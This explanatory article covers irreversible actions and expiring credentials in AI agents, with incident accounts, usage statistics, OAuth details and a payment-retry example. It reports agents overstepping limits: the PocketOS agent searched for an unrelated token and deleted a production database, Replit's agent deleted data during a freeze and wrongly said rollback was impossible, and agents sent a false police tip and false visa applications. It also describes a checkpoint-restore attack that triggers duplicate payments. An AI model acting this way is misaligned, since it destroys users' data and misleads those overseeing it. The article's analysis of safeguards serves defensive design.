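# Irreversible actions and credential expiry in autonomous AI agents

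## Agents, side effects and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a command line, a database or an email service, and they let an agent delete files, send messages, make payments and publish text. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that the person or agent responsible can neither restore what was there before nor remedy the consequences. An agent also needs credentials, such as passwords and tokens, to prove its identity to a service, and these can expire or stop working partway through a task. People have long faced both problems, but agents make them more pressing because they act quickly and in long sequences, often with nobody watching.

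### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and passes the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests the command that prints the file, and once the file's text is in its prompt, it can request an edit.

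The model produces only text, and the harness carries out some of that text as actions. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm mostly when somebody believes it and acts on it, whereas a wrong tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, and the user may learn of it only from the closing message, if at all. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that must change course in the middle of a task, explains this difference by distinguishing two kinds of state. An agent's epistemic state is its context, the information and beliefs it has accumulated, and truncating the context always rolls it back. World state is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside the context, and it can be rolled back only in part, depending on the action. A user who dislikes an answer can erase the last ten messages and ask again, but if the agent sent an email during those messages, erasing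 them does not recall it. The agent may also lose its record of having sent the email and send another.

An agent's picture of the world can also be wrong. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on recovery from agents' mistakes, describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It tried to move each file into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one after another, and then took the empty original folder as a sign of success. When the user asked for the files back, the agent could not find them because its context included a folder that had never existed on the disk.

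### Side effects, restoration and compensation

A side effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists purchases, emails, deleted files, wider permissions and web requests that carry sensitive data as examples. If the address of a page contains the user's social security number, just fetching the page sends that number to whoever runs the site.

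People can reverse a side effect in two ways. Restoration puts back the exact prior state. For example, if an agent garbles a private file, its owner can replace it with a saved copy. Compensation makes up for the action without restoring the exact prior state. A refund, the usual example, returns the buyer's money, but both transactions stay on the books, and the buyer went without the money in between. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, warn that the availability of a refund does not prove that an action is compensable, because the action's other consequences may have no limit. They also found that deleting something newly created does not always restore the prior state. In SQLite, a common database program, creating and then removing a certain kind of table left behind an empty internal table.

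Once the wrong person has read an email, the earlier state cannot be restored because, as Vanlightly observes, nobody can unread it. Whether anything can compensate for the mistake depends on the email's contents. A second email can adequately correct a wrong meeting time but does very little to remedy a leaked list of salaries.

*POLAR* (2026), a system that looks for ways to undo an agent's proposed action before the action runs, scores each step by how fully it can be undone. A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, a weight that comes from an annotation on the tool. A step that can only be compensated for scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents what the compensation fails to recover. With a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2, the step scores 0.8. An external side effect, or a step that irreversibly uses something up, scores 0. Compensation therefore gets partial credit, though the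 scores can be no better than the annotations behind them.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- There is a full record of the prior state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The responsible party can already write that state back, without another person's intervention.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

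An audit log, which records what happened and when, may include the prior state without giving anyone the ability to restore it.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends heavily on the setting. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, a storage service that held copies. Baude apparently had the means to restore them, and nothing in the story suggests that an outsider had relied on the files being gone. The agent had not restored anything and asked Baude whether he could, so the same deletion may be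 reversible for a person but not for the agent acting alone.

Deleted data cannot be restored without a copy, even by someone with permission to restore it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

If an agent publishes a post by mistake and deletes it an hour later, the account's owner can restore the page exactly as it was, but people have read the post, and some may have copied it or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. When a change merely triggers a notification as a side effect, they rate the change by whether it is recoverable. They concede that a reviewer who counts every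 notification as a disclosure would rate more actions as irreversible, and the boundary does need clearer guidance.

Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase work done since. In their file experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then simulated a later edit by a colleague. In all eight trials, restoring the saved copy of the whole file returned it exactly to its original state, which removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work.

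Whether an action is reversible depends on its setting, so the name of a command is a poor guide. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a richer text editor was lost in all three browsers, while one on a page that saved every keystroke locally survived in all of them. The browsers ran under different test conditions, so the results do not isolate the browser as the cause, but they do show that "close tab" cannot have a fixed reversibility label. *POLAR* also considers the setting when an action can be reversed only within some bound. The action keeps its score if the bound still holds in the current state, and otherwise its score drops to zero.

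### Severity and authorization

Whether an action can be reversed is a separate question from how much harm it does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, lists reversibility separately from criticality, which it defines as the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. The paper classes sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. Most sent emails are harmless, however, and reversible actions can cause harm. An agent that locks a company's staff out of the payroll system may be able to lift the lock within a minute of noticing, but by then the wages are late. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action that someone can compensate for may still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives.

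Whether an action was authorized is separate from whether it can be undone. A user who asks an agent to delete six months of promotional email has authorized the deletion, but still can't recover a message that turns out to have mattered. Authorization can also be vaguer than it looks. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes every file on it. An action that nobody authorized may also turn out to be reversible. Vanlightly recalls that an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, one of its users, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back.

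### Credentials and permissions

Lemkin had forbidden the deletion, but the agent could still carry it out because telling an agent to leave a database alone doesn't change its credentials or permissions. A credential is a secret or token that a service uses to identify a caller and determine what the caller may do. A permission is one of the actions the caller may take.

The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) relays reports that US banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts, many of them apparently using the customers' own valid logins. An agent with a customer's login can do whatever the customer can do online, including moving money. The investor David Sacks, whom The Blaze quotes, preferred read-only access as an interim step, which would let an agent see a balance but not change anything. He also favoured official connections between banks and agents, because a customer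 can limit or revoke one without giving up the login.

### Why the length of a task matters

Tomašev and colleagues describe delegated work that runs for days or weeks. Longer tasks involve more actions, and so more chances of a bad one. If each tool call carries a small probability *p* of an irreversible mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of one in a thousand, ten calls give a chance of about 1 percent and five hundred give about 39 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, since one false belief can spoil every call that follows it, as happened with the Gemini user's files. An agent may also lose detail from early in a long task. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it grows past a set size, so a warning from the start of a task may reach a much later call only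 in condensed form.

People also supervise individual actions less when tasks are more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows. Supervision also declines as users get used to the agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. In separate research on coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, which include which commands to run.

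Anthropic does not read this as neglect, because experienced users interrupted Claude Code in around 9 percent of turns, against 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is sensible for most work but less so for irreversible actions, which a late interruption cannot undo. The figures come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude did the classifying. Even so, they fit the view of Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery. He says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that the risk rises sharply when someone gives an agent a difficult, long-running task and walks away.

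Access is also more likely to expire during a long task. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so in 12 percent of cases to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. That figure includes access the agent never had as well as access that expired. Stopping to ask is harmless, but an agent that meets a barrier may instead keep going. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April 2026 did so after running into a barrier.

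Developers address these problems in four main ways. A confirmation gate, which is a check outside the agent, holds a tool call until a person or program approves it. Reversible design changes the action or its surroundings so that someone can undo it later, for instance by archiving emails instead of deleting them. Least privilege gives the agent only the permissions its task requires. Developers can also rely on the agent's judgement, by training and instructing the model to recognise a dangerous step and to stop or ask before taking it.

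## Recorded losses and how common irreversible actions are

Most of what the public knows about agents' irreversible actions comes from accounts of single incidents, often written by the person who lost the data. In several of the best-known cases, the data was later recovered. These accounts show how losses happen, but not how often. The best available figures on frequency come from Anthropic's study of almost a million tool calls.

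### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database those companies relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he published the next day.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send Railway commands. The agent searched for one and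 found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know it could also be used to delete volumes.

The agent then sent a single request with the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's identifier. Railway's API ran the command immediately, with no confirmation step. The volume held production data. Crane believed its backups were gone too, because according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. He says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

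When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, and so did much of the press. The reply is weaker evidence than a confession, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from its context, which may not match what caused the action. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but that rule covers only git, a program that manages versions of code. The deletion request itself is beyond dispute, since Crane and Railway both published it.

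Early reports treated the data as lost. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and that he had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that his customers had lost reservations and new signups. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" among the consequences.

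Railway recovered the data, as both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed to ABC News, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The recovery took Cooper's team about 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, roughly two days after the deletion. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. Neither Crane nor Cooper specifies which copy the team used. The claim of a full recovery comes from the two companies involved, but Crane had already contacted lawyers and had good reason to object if anything was missing.

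Restoring the records did not undo the disruption that weekend. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews (2026) accurately reported that rental businesses "temporarily lost access" to their records.

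The deletion was irreversible for PocketOS under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because neither Crane nor his agent could restore the data without help from Railway's staff, which was not guaranteed. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway to recover a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that this API command deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway's 48-hour recovery window applied only when customers deleted a volume from the dashboard, the web page where they manage their services.

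Railway has since removed that difference. On 1 May, it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours, and gave an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

The companies disagree about the cause. Crane blames Cursor for an agent that ignored its rules, and Railway for an API that required no confirmation and tokens that he says could not be narrowed. Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token and an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make that option obvious. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports finding no public statement from Cursor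 or Anthropic. Each explanation favors the person giving it, but they are compatible, and a change at any of these points might have prevented the loss.

### Other reported deletions

The data that Replit's agent deleted in July 2025 was also recovered, because Jason Lemkin's rollback worked. Later articles often mention only the deletion. Futurism, for instance, mentions in passing that the agent "deleted a key company database", and a reader who knew only that line would think the data was lost.

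In a blog post promoting a new version of its product, the database software company Prisma also mentions a production database wiped during a freeze and an agent that dropped 87 database tables. Vendors have a commercial reason to collect such stories. Their lists are useful for finding cases, but each case needs checking against an account from someone involved.

Futurism's main story is about a man named Davidov, whose wife's photos disappeared after he gave Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, access to them. He called Apple's support line and learned that iCloud, Apple's online storage service, could restore an earlier backup. As with PocketOS, the storage provider had the means of recovery, and the user learned of it only by asking.

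According to Tom's Hardware, a user asked one of Google's agents to clear a cache, a store of temporary files, and the agent wiped an entire drive. The agent then suggested ways to recover the files, but the user reported that the recovery program Recuva could not bring back any images, videos or other media. The user's account is the only evidence for the incident. If it is accurate, this is the clearest permanent loss among these cases, since the user apparently had no other copy and no provider who could restore one.

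### The television season

The loss of a television season that Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 may not have involved an AI agent. Unnamed sources claimed to the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had let an agent into its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's report that the deletion had wiped out hundreds of days of work. Tom's Hardware found no report of the agent's role on the server, so it is unclear whether the alleged deletion went beyond the agent's instructions.

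The broadcaster TV4 changed its explanation over the course of a day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first described a technical fault and said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. By about three in the afternoon, TV4 had publicly blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, citing its investigation. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

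Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* noted that Lindqvist had not entirely ruled out AI in her early statements, and the phrase "human factor" could cover a decision to give an agent access. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) later reported that TV4's investigation found human error, with no AI involved. TV4 commissioned the programme, so it is not a neutral investigator. But its finding is on the record and the claim against the agent comes from anonymous sources, so the case should not count as an agent's deletion unless better evidence appears.

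TV4 says nobody could restore the edit because a backup failed, which would have mattered no matter who deleted the files. The raw footage survived, and the production team is re-editing the season for a premiere in 2027 instead of 22 November. The new edit will compensate for the loss but will not restore the original edit.

### Actions that reach outsiders

Deletions are the most common loss in these reports, perhaps because the victims notice quickly and know whom to blame. Actions aimed at outsiders are often harder to reverse, since restoring a backup doesn't recall a sent message. The Insider mentions an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude in other organisations' systems. In one case the model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and in another the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website.

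Anthropic could withdraw the applications and warn the police, but it could not give back any time officials had already spent on them. An official who receives a false tip may have no way to tell that an agent sent it. Such incidents may therefore stay unknown until a developer searches its own records and publishes what it finds.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

These accounts do not establish how often agents cause losses, because they do not include the number of agent runs that ended without trouble. Ten destructive deletions would be alarming among a thousand runs and almost negligible among a billion. Serious losses are also more likely to be publicized than minor ones. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of Leib's report, whereas someone who restores a folder from a backup in five minutes has little reason to tell anyone. The incidents also do not establish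 whether agents are more dangerous than people, who delete production data by mistake too, as TV4 believes somebody did at Mastiff.

### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic supplied the missing denominator by sampling ordinary use. It drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. Claude read each call in context, including the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic set no strict criteria for each score and advises using the scores only for comparisons.

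The company grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The average risk was 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records and 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live web applications. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Since nobody can unsend a reminder, a low risk score does not mean an action is reversible.

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 percent of calls in the sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way.

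The 0.8 percent of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample. It includes actions the user wanted, such as sending an email exactly as requested, so it is not an error rate. About 27 percent of all calls had no apparent human involvement, but these figures don't show how many of those calls were also irreversible. The share that were both could be anywhere from zero to 0.8 percent of all calls.

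A small share per call can still add up over a long task. If each call independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in *n* calls would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ:

| Calls in the run | Expected irreversible actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | about 33 percent |
| 500 | 4 | about 98 percent |

Real calls are not independent, which can substantially change the result. Suppose that all agents made the same number of calls, but all the irreversible calls came from 5 percent of agents, such as those that answer customers' emails. Those agents would act irreversibly in 16 percent of their calls. The overall share would still be 0.8 percent, but only about 5 percent of 500-call runs would contain an irreversible action, and each of those runs would contain about 80. Anthropic could not link the API calls into sessions,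 so it could not measure how concentrated the irreversible actions are.

Most runs are also short. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, Claude works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops. The longest 0.1 percent of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. The calculation for 500 calls therefore applies to a small but growing share of use.

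The sample may also understate the share of irreversible actions in some kinds of work. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits the same files hundreds of times counts for far more than one that makes a single payment. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where programmers can often undo an edit by restoring a saved version. Agents that handle customer service or purchases might take irreversible actions much more often than the average across all calls.

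Claude's ratings are another source of error. When Anthropic checked some of them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But customers may also have had people review an agent's work later, where Claude could not see it. Claude also could not reliably tell real actions from tests, so some of the trades and data thefts in the sample may have been simulations.

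Reversibility is especially hard to judge from a call's context because it can depend on a service's internal rules. A volumeDelete request to Railway's API used to take effect immediately. After Railway changed the API, the same request left 48 hours for recovery. A model could see identical text in both cases and would need to know about the change to rate the requests differently.

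## How expiry, revocation and lockout interrupt a long task

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to get past a credential mismatch. More routinely, credentials expire, their owners revoke them, or services lock accounts. Any of these can stop a task halfway, and someone then has to work out which actions have already taken effect.

### The life of a token

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for a person without learning that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and duration of access. The printing service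 sends the token with each request, and the photo site checks that it has not expired and covers the photos. When an agent uses a service that relies on OAuth, the agent's harness takes the place of the printing service.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) recommends token lifetimes of an hour or less, to limit the harm if a token leaks. To spare the user from signing in every hour, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token. The program sends this token only to the authorization server, which checks it and returns a new access token with the same or narrower scope. Some servers also return a new refresh token, and the program must then discard the old one. If the server doesn't return a new one, the old one still works, according to *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for developers.

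Rotation, which means replacing the refresh token at every use, helps a server detect theft. For programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as apps on a user's computer, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, RFC 9700, requires the server either to rotate the refresh token or to tie it cryptographically to one copy of the program.

Revocation ends access before the scheduled expiry. Under RFC 9700, a server may revoke refresh tokens automatically when the user changes a password or logs out. It should also expire refresh tokens that have gone unused for a period, so an agent can lose access while it waits for a person to answer a question.

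The harness can often calculate when an access token will expire. Jones and Hardt's sample response, for instance, includes a field giving the token's lifetime as 3,600 seconds. Refresh tokens have no equivalent standard field. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft by Google engineer Watson (2026), would add one, and another for when the user's authorization ends. A developer could then check before an overnight task that the agent's access would last until morning.

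### When the harness cannot refresh

In Hardt's specification, the authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token. Without one, the agent can work only until its access token expires, and the user may then have to sign in and approve the access again. That takes a minute if the user is at a desk, but an overnight task may sit idle for hours until the user returns.

A harness may also have no way to give a running task a fresh token. GitLab's *Composite-identity OAuth token TTL is shorter than the DAP workload timeout* describes this problem in the company's Duo Agent Platform, which runs agents on software projects. The agents' OAuth token for git lasts one hour, but a job may run for two, so git operations begin to fail about an hour into a long job.

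GitLab's developers noticed that a job can outlast its token, which expires after an hour. They warn that the failures look intermittent and are awkward to diagnose, because short jobs never fail and long ones fail only partway through. Jobs that pause for human input are the most likely to fail, since the hour keeps running during the pause. If a reviewer is slow to respond at a confirmation gate, the token can expire before the job resumes.

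As of September 2026, the issue proposed three remedies. GitLab could refresh the token during the job, which would be the most complete solution but needs a new way to reach a running job. It could shorten the job's time limit to match the token's lifetime, which is the least work but rules out long tasks. Or it could create a separate git credential that lasts as long as the job. GitLab's security team preferred to keep the token short-lived if a way to refresh it became available. The issue explains how the failure happens but doesn't include a count of the jobs stopped by it.

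### Errors that do not give the cause

When a token stops working, the service returns an error, but the error may not identify the cause. In Jones and Hardt's standard, the code *invalid_token* covers tokens that are expired, revoked, malformed or "invalid for other reasons". The service can add a description such as "The access token expired", but it does not have to. If the request carried no credentials, the service should leave out the error code too.

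An agent that receives only "unauthorized" cannot tell whether its access has expired or whether it ever had any. This matters because an expired token calls for a refresh, while a revoked one may mean that the owner wants the agent to stop. An agent that treats both as obstacles may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

The harness can narrow down the cause by attempting a refresh. If the refresh succeeds, the access token had probably only expired. If the authorization server rejects the refresh token, retrying will not help, and somebody needs to sign in again. Codex developer Traut explains in *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior* that Codex used to treat an expired, used or revoked refresh token as a temporary fault and keep retrying. His change made Codex stop retrying after permanent faults and tell the user how to fix them.

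### Parallel workers and rotating tokens

Rotation causes trouble when several workers share one refresh token. Suppose that workers A and B both hold refresh token R0:

1. A sends R0 to the authorization server and receives a new refresh token, R1. The server invalidates R0.
2. B, which has no record of the change, also sends R0.
3. The server detects the reuse of an invalid token, which could mean that someone has stolen it, and revokes R1.

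Neither worker can refresh any longer, although nobody has stolen anything. The IETF accepts this outcome. The server cannot tell which request came from an attacker, so it stops both and makes the legitimate program obtain a new authorization.

*Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server* (Traut, 2026) responds to a related problem in Codex, where users kept reporting a message that their refresh token "was already used". As a partial remedy, a copy of the program would already check the credentials file on disk before refreshing, in case another copy had saved newer tokens there.

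Traut found that this check could fail when a user with two copies open signed in to a different account. The busy copy would refresh its token for the old account but not save the new token, because the file now belonged to the new account. The idle copy would still hold the old refresh token and fail at its next task. His change doesn't restore the idle copy's access, but it makes the refresh fail immediately with a clearer error.

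OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, a guide to running Codex on automated build systems, tells developers not to share one credentials file among concurrent jobs. It also warns against copying the original file back at the start of each run, because this overwrites newer tokens. If another job has already rotated the token, a person must sign in on a trusted machine and replace the file. For most automated jobs, OpenAI recommends an API key instead, which avoids the refresh cycle.

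WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of sign-in software, recommends a conditional write, which changes a stored record only if the record still holds the value the worker last read. This prevents a slow worker from replacing a new token with an old one. Alternatively, a single process can do all the refreshing and hand out access tokens to the workers.

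### Failures that look like success

An expired token does the least harm when the task visibly stops. If a tool instead catches the authorization error and returns an empty list, an agent looking for unpaid invoices would report that there are none. Shell scripts can hide errors in a similar way, because a script normally returns the exit status of its last command. If an upload fails and the next command prints "done", the script counts as successful.

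The Gemini agent that destroyed a user's files also carried on after a failed command, although that failure had nothing to do with credentials. Expired access can be even harder to notice because many steps don't require access. An agent on GitLab's platform could lose access to the shared code and keep editing its own copy. Its record would show an hour of successful edits that hadn't reached the rest of the team.

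The agent's closing message is therefore poor evidence that a task succeeded. A better check is to query the service afterwards with a working credential. For example, if the agent was supposed to upload a file, the harness can download it and compare it with the original.

### Three kinds of lockout

Account lockout is harder to fix than expiry because refreshing the credential does not unlock the account. A lockout can follow repeated failed sign-ins, a change to the credential, or a decision by the provider. The agents in the examples below are hypothetical, so the examples show how each kind of lockout could happen but not how often.

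NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, limit consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password, to 100 on one account. The service must then disable the authenticator, and the user has to link it to the account again before using it. Agencies may choose a lower limit. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the need for account recovery. A hundred different guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

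An agent that tries an outdated password every three seconds would reach the NIST limit of 100 failures in five minutes. If it was using its owner's account, the owner would lose that way of signing in too. The limit covers sign-in attempts, so a request with an expired access token would not normally count towards it, although a service may limit such requests separately.

An agent can also cut off its own access by doing what its user asked. If it replaces a weak password, the server may revoke the account's refresh tokens, including the agent's. An agent that deletes unused API keys could delete the one its harness depends on, and creating another may require the access it has just lost. The owner then needs a second way to sign in. If the recovery code goes to a mailbox on the same account, the owner may be locked out too. It is safer to check that another way to sign in works before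 the agent changes or removes a credential.

Finally, a provider can suspend an account because its activity resembles fraud or breaks the provider's rules. The banks that found agents using customers' own logins, for instance, might have trouble telling such an agent from a thief with a stolen password. Only the provider can lift the suspension, even if the owner still knows the right password. The owner may also lose access to the account's records of what the agent did before the suspension.

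### A payment interrupted at step 20

Suppose an agent has to pay 40 supplier invoices of $500 each. Each payment is one step and takes three minutes, so the task takes 120 minutes, but the bank's access token lasts 60. Step 20 runs from minute 57 to minute 60. The agent sends the payment just before the token expires, but the connection drops and no reply arrives. When the agent resends the request a few seconds later, the bank returns *invalid_token*.

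The expired-token error applies only to the second request. The bank may have accepted the first one while the token was still valid, so the agent might wrongly conclude that the payment failed.

| Invoices | State | Effect of a naive retry |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Paid, and the bank has confirmed each payment | If the agent restarts the whole task, it pays all 19 again |
| 20 | Unknown | If the first request went through, the agent pays again |
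| 21–40 | Not yet sent | The agent pays each one once, as intended |

Restarting the task would cost an extra $9,500, or $10,000 if invoice 20 had also gone through. Retrying from invoice 20 reduces the possible overpayment to $500. Skipping invoice 20 is not clearly safer. If *q* is the probability that the first request went through, retrying overpays the supplier with probability *q*, and skipping leaves the supplier unpaid with probability 1 − *q*. The agent has little basis for estimating *q*, because it sees the same dropped connection whether the bank never received the request or had already paid.

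### Resuming without paying twice

The harness could have avoided the expiry by refreshing the token early. Before each step, it can compare the time left on the token with the time the step should take. If it refreshes whenever fewer than five minutes remain, it will do so at minute 57, before step 20, and at minute 114, before step 39, and no step will outlast its token. But early refresh doesn't prevent revocation, and a connection can drop at any time, so the agent still needs a safe way to retry.

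An idempotency key is a label that lets a service avoid carrying out the same request twice. The harness creates one for invoice 20, saves it and sends it with the payment request. The bank stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored outcome without paying a second time. If the first request never arrived, the bank treats the retry as new and makes the payment. The supplier gets $500 once in either case, so the agent can retry without finding out what happened to the first request. This works only if the bank supports such keys and still has this one stored. If the user takes a week to regain access to the account, the bank may have discarded the key.

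The harness also needs a log of completed effects so that it can resume in the right place. It should keep this log outside the agent's context, which it may shorten during a long task. Before each payment, the harness writes an entry with the invoice number and the key, then adds the bank's reply when it arrives. If the harness wrote the entry only after the reply, the log would have no record of invoice 20.

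When the agent regains access, the log contains 19 payments with replies and one without. The harness skips the first 19, resends the payment for invoice 20 with its saved idempotency key, and then continues with invoice 21. If the bank doesn't support idempotency keys, the harness should first look for the payment in the account's history. If the history is unclear, a person should decide whether to pay, because trying to recover a duplicate payment might fail.

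### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail when a harness restores an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. In the paper's example, an agent sends Bob $500 and labels the transfer with a random reference number. It then contacts a service that Bob controls, which crashes the agent with a malformed reply. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and pays again with a new reference number. The bank accepts the second transfer as a separate payment, and Bob can repeat the attack to get more.

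Ordinary programs can avoid this by producing the same request again after a restart. Language models often don't. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. They tested the attack on Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. Duplicate payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

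The experiment shows that the attack works, but it doesn't measure how often restored agents pay twice. The researchers used only one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore was most likely to cause a duplicate. The result also depends on the agent choosing a new reference number each time. A harness that derived the key from the invoice number would send the same key after a restore, and a bank that honoured that key would reject the duplicate. Outside the experiment, Zheng and colleagues still found reports of repeated or stale tool effects, including duplicate charges and emails, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

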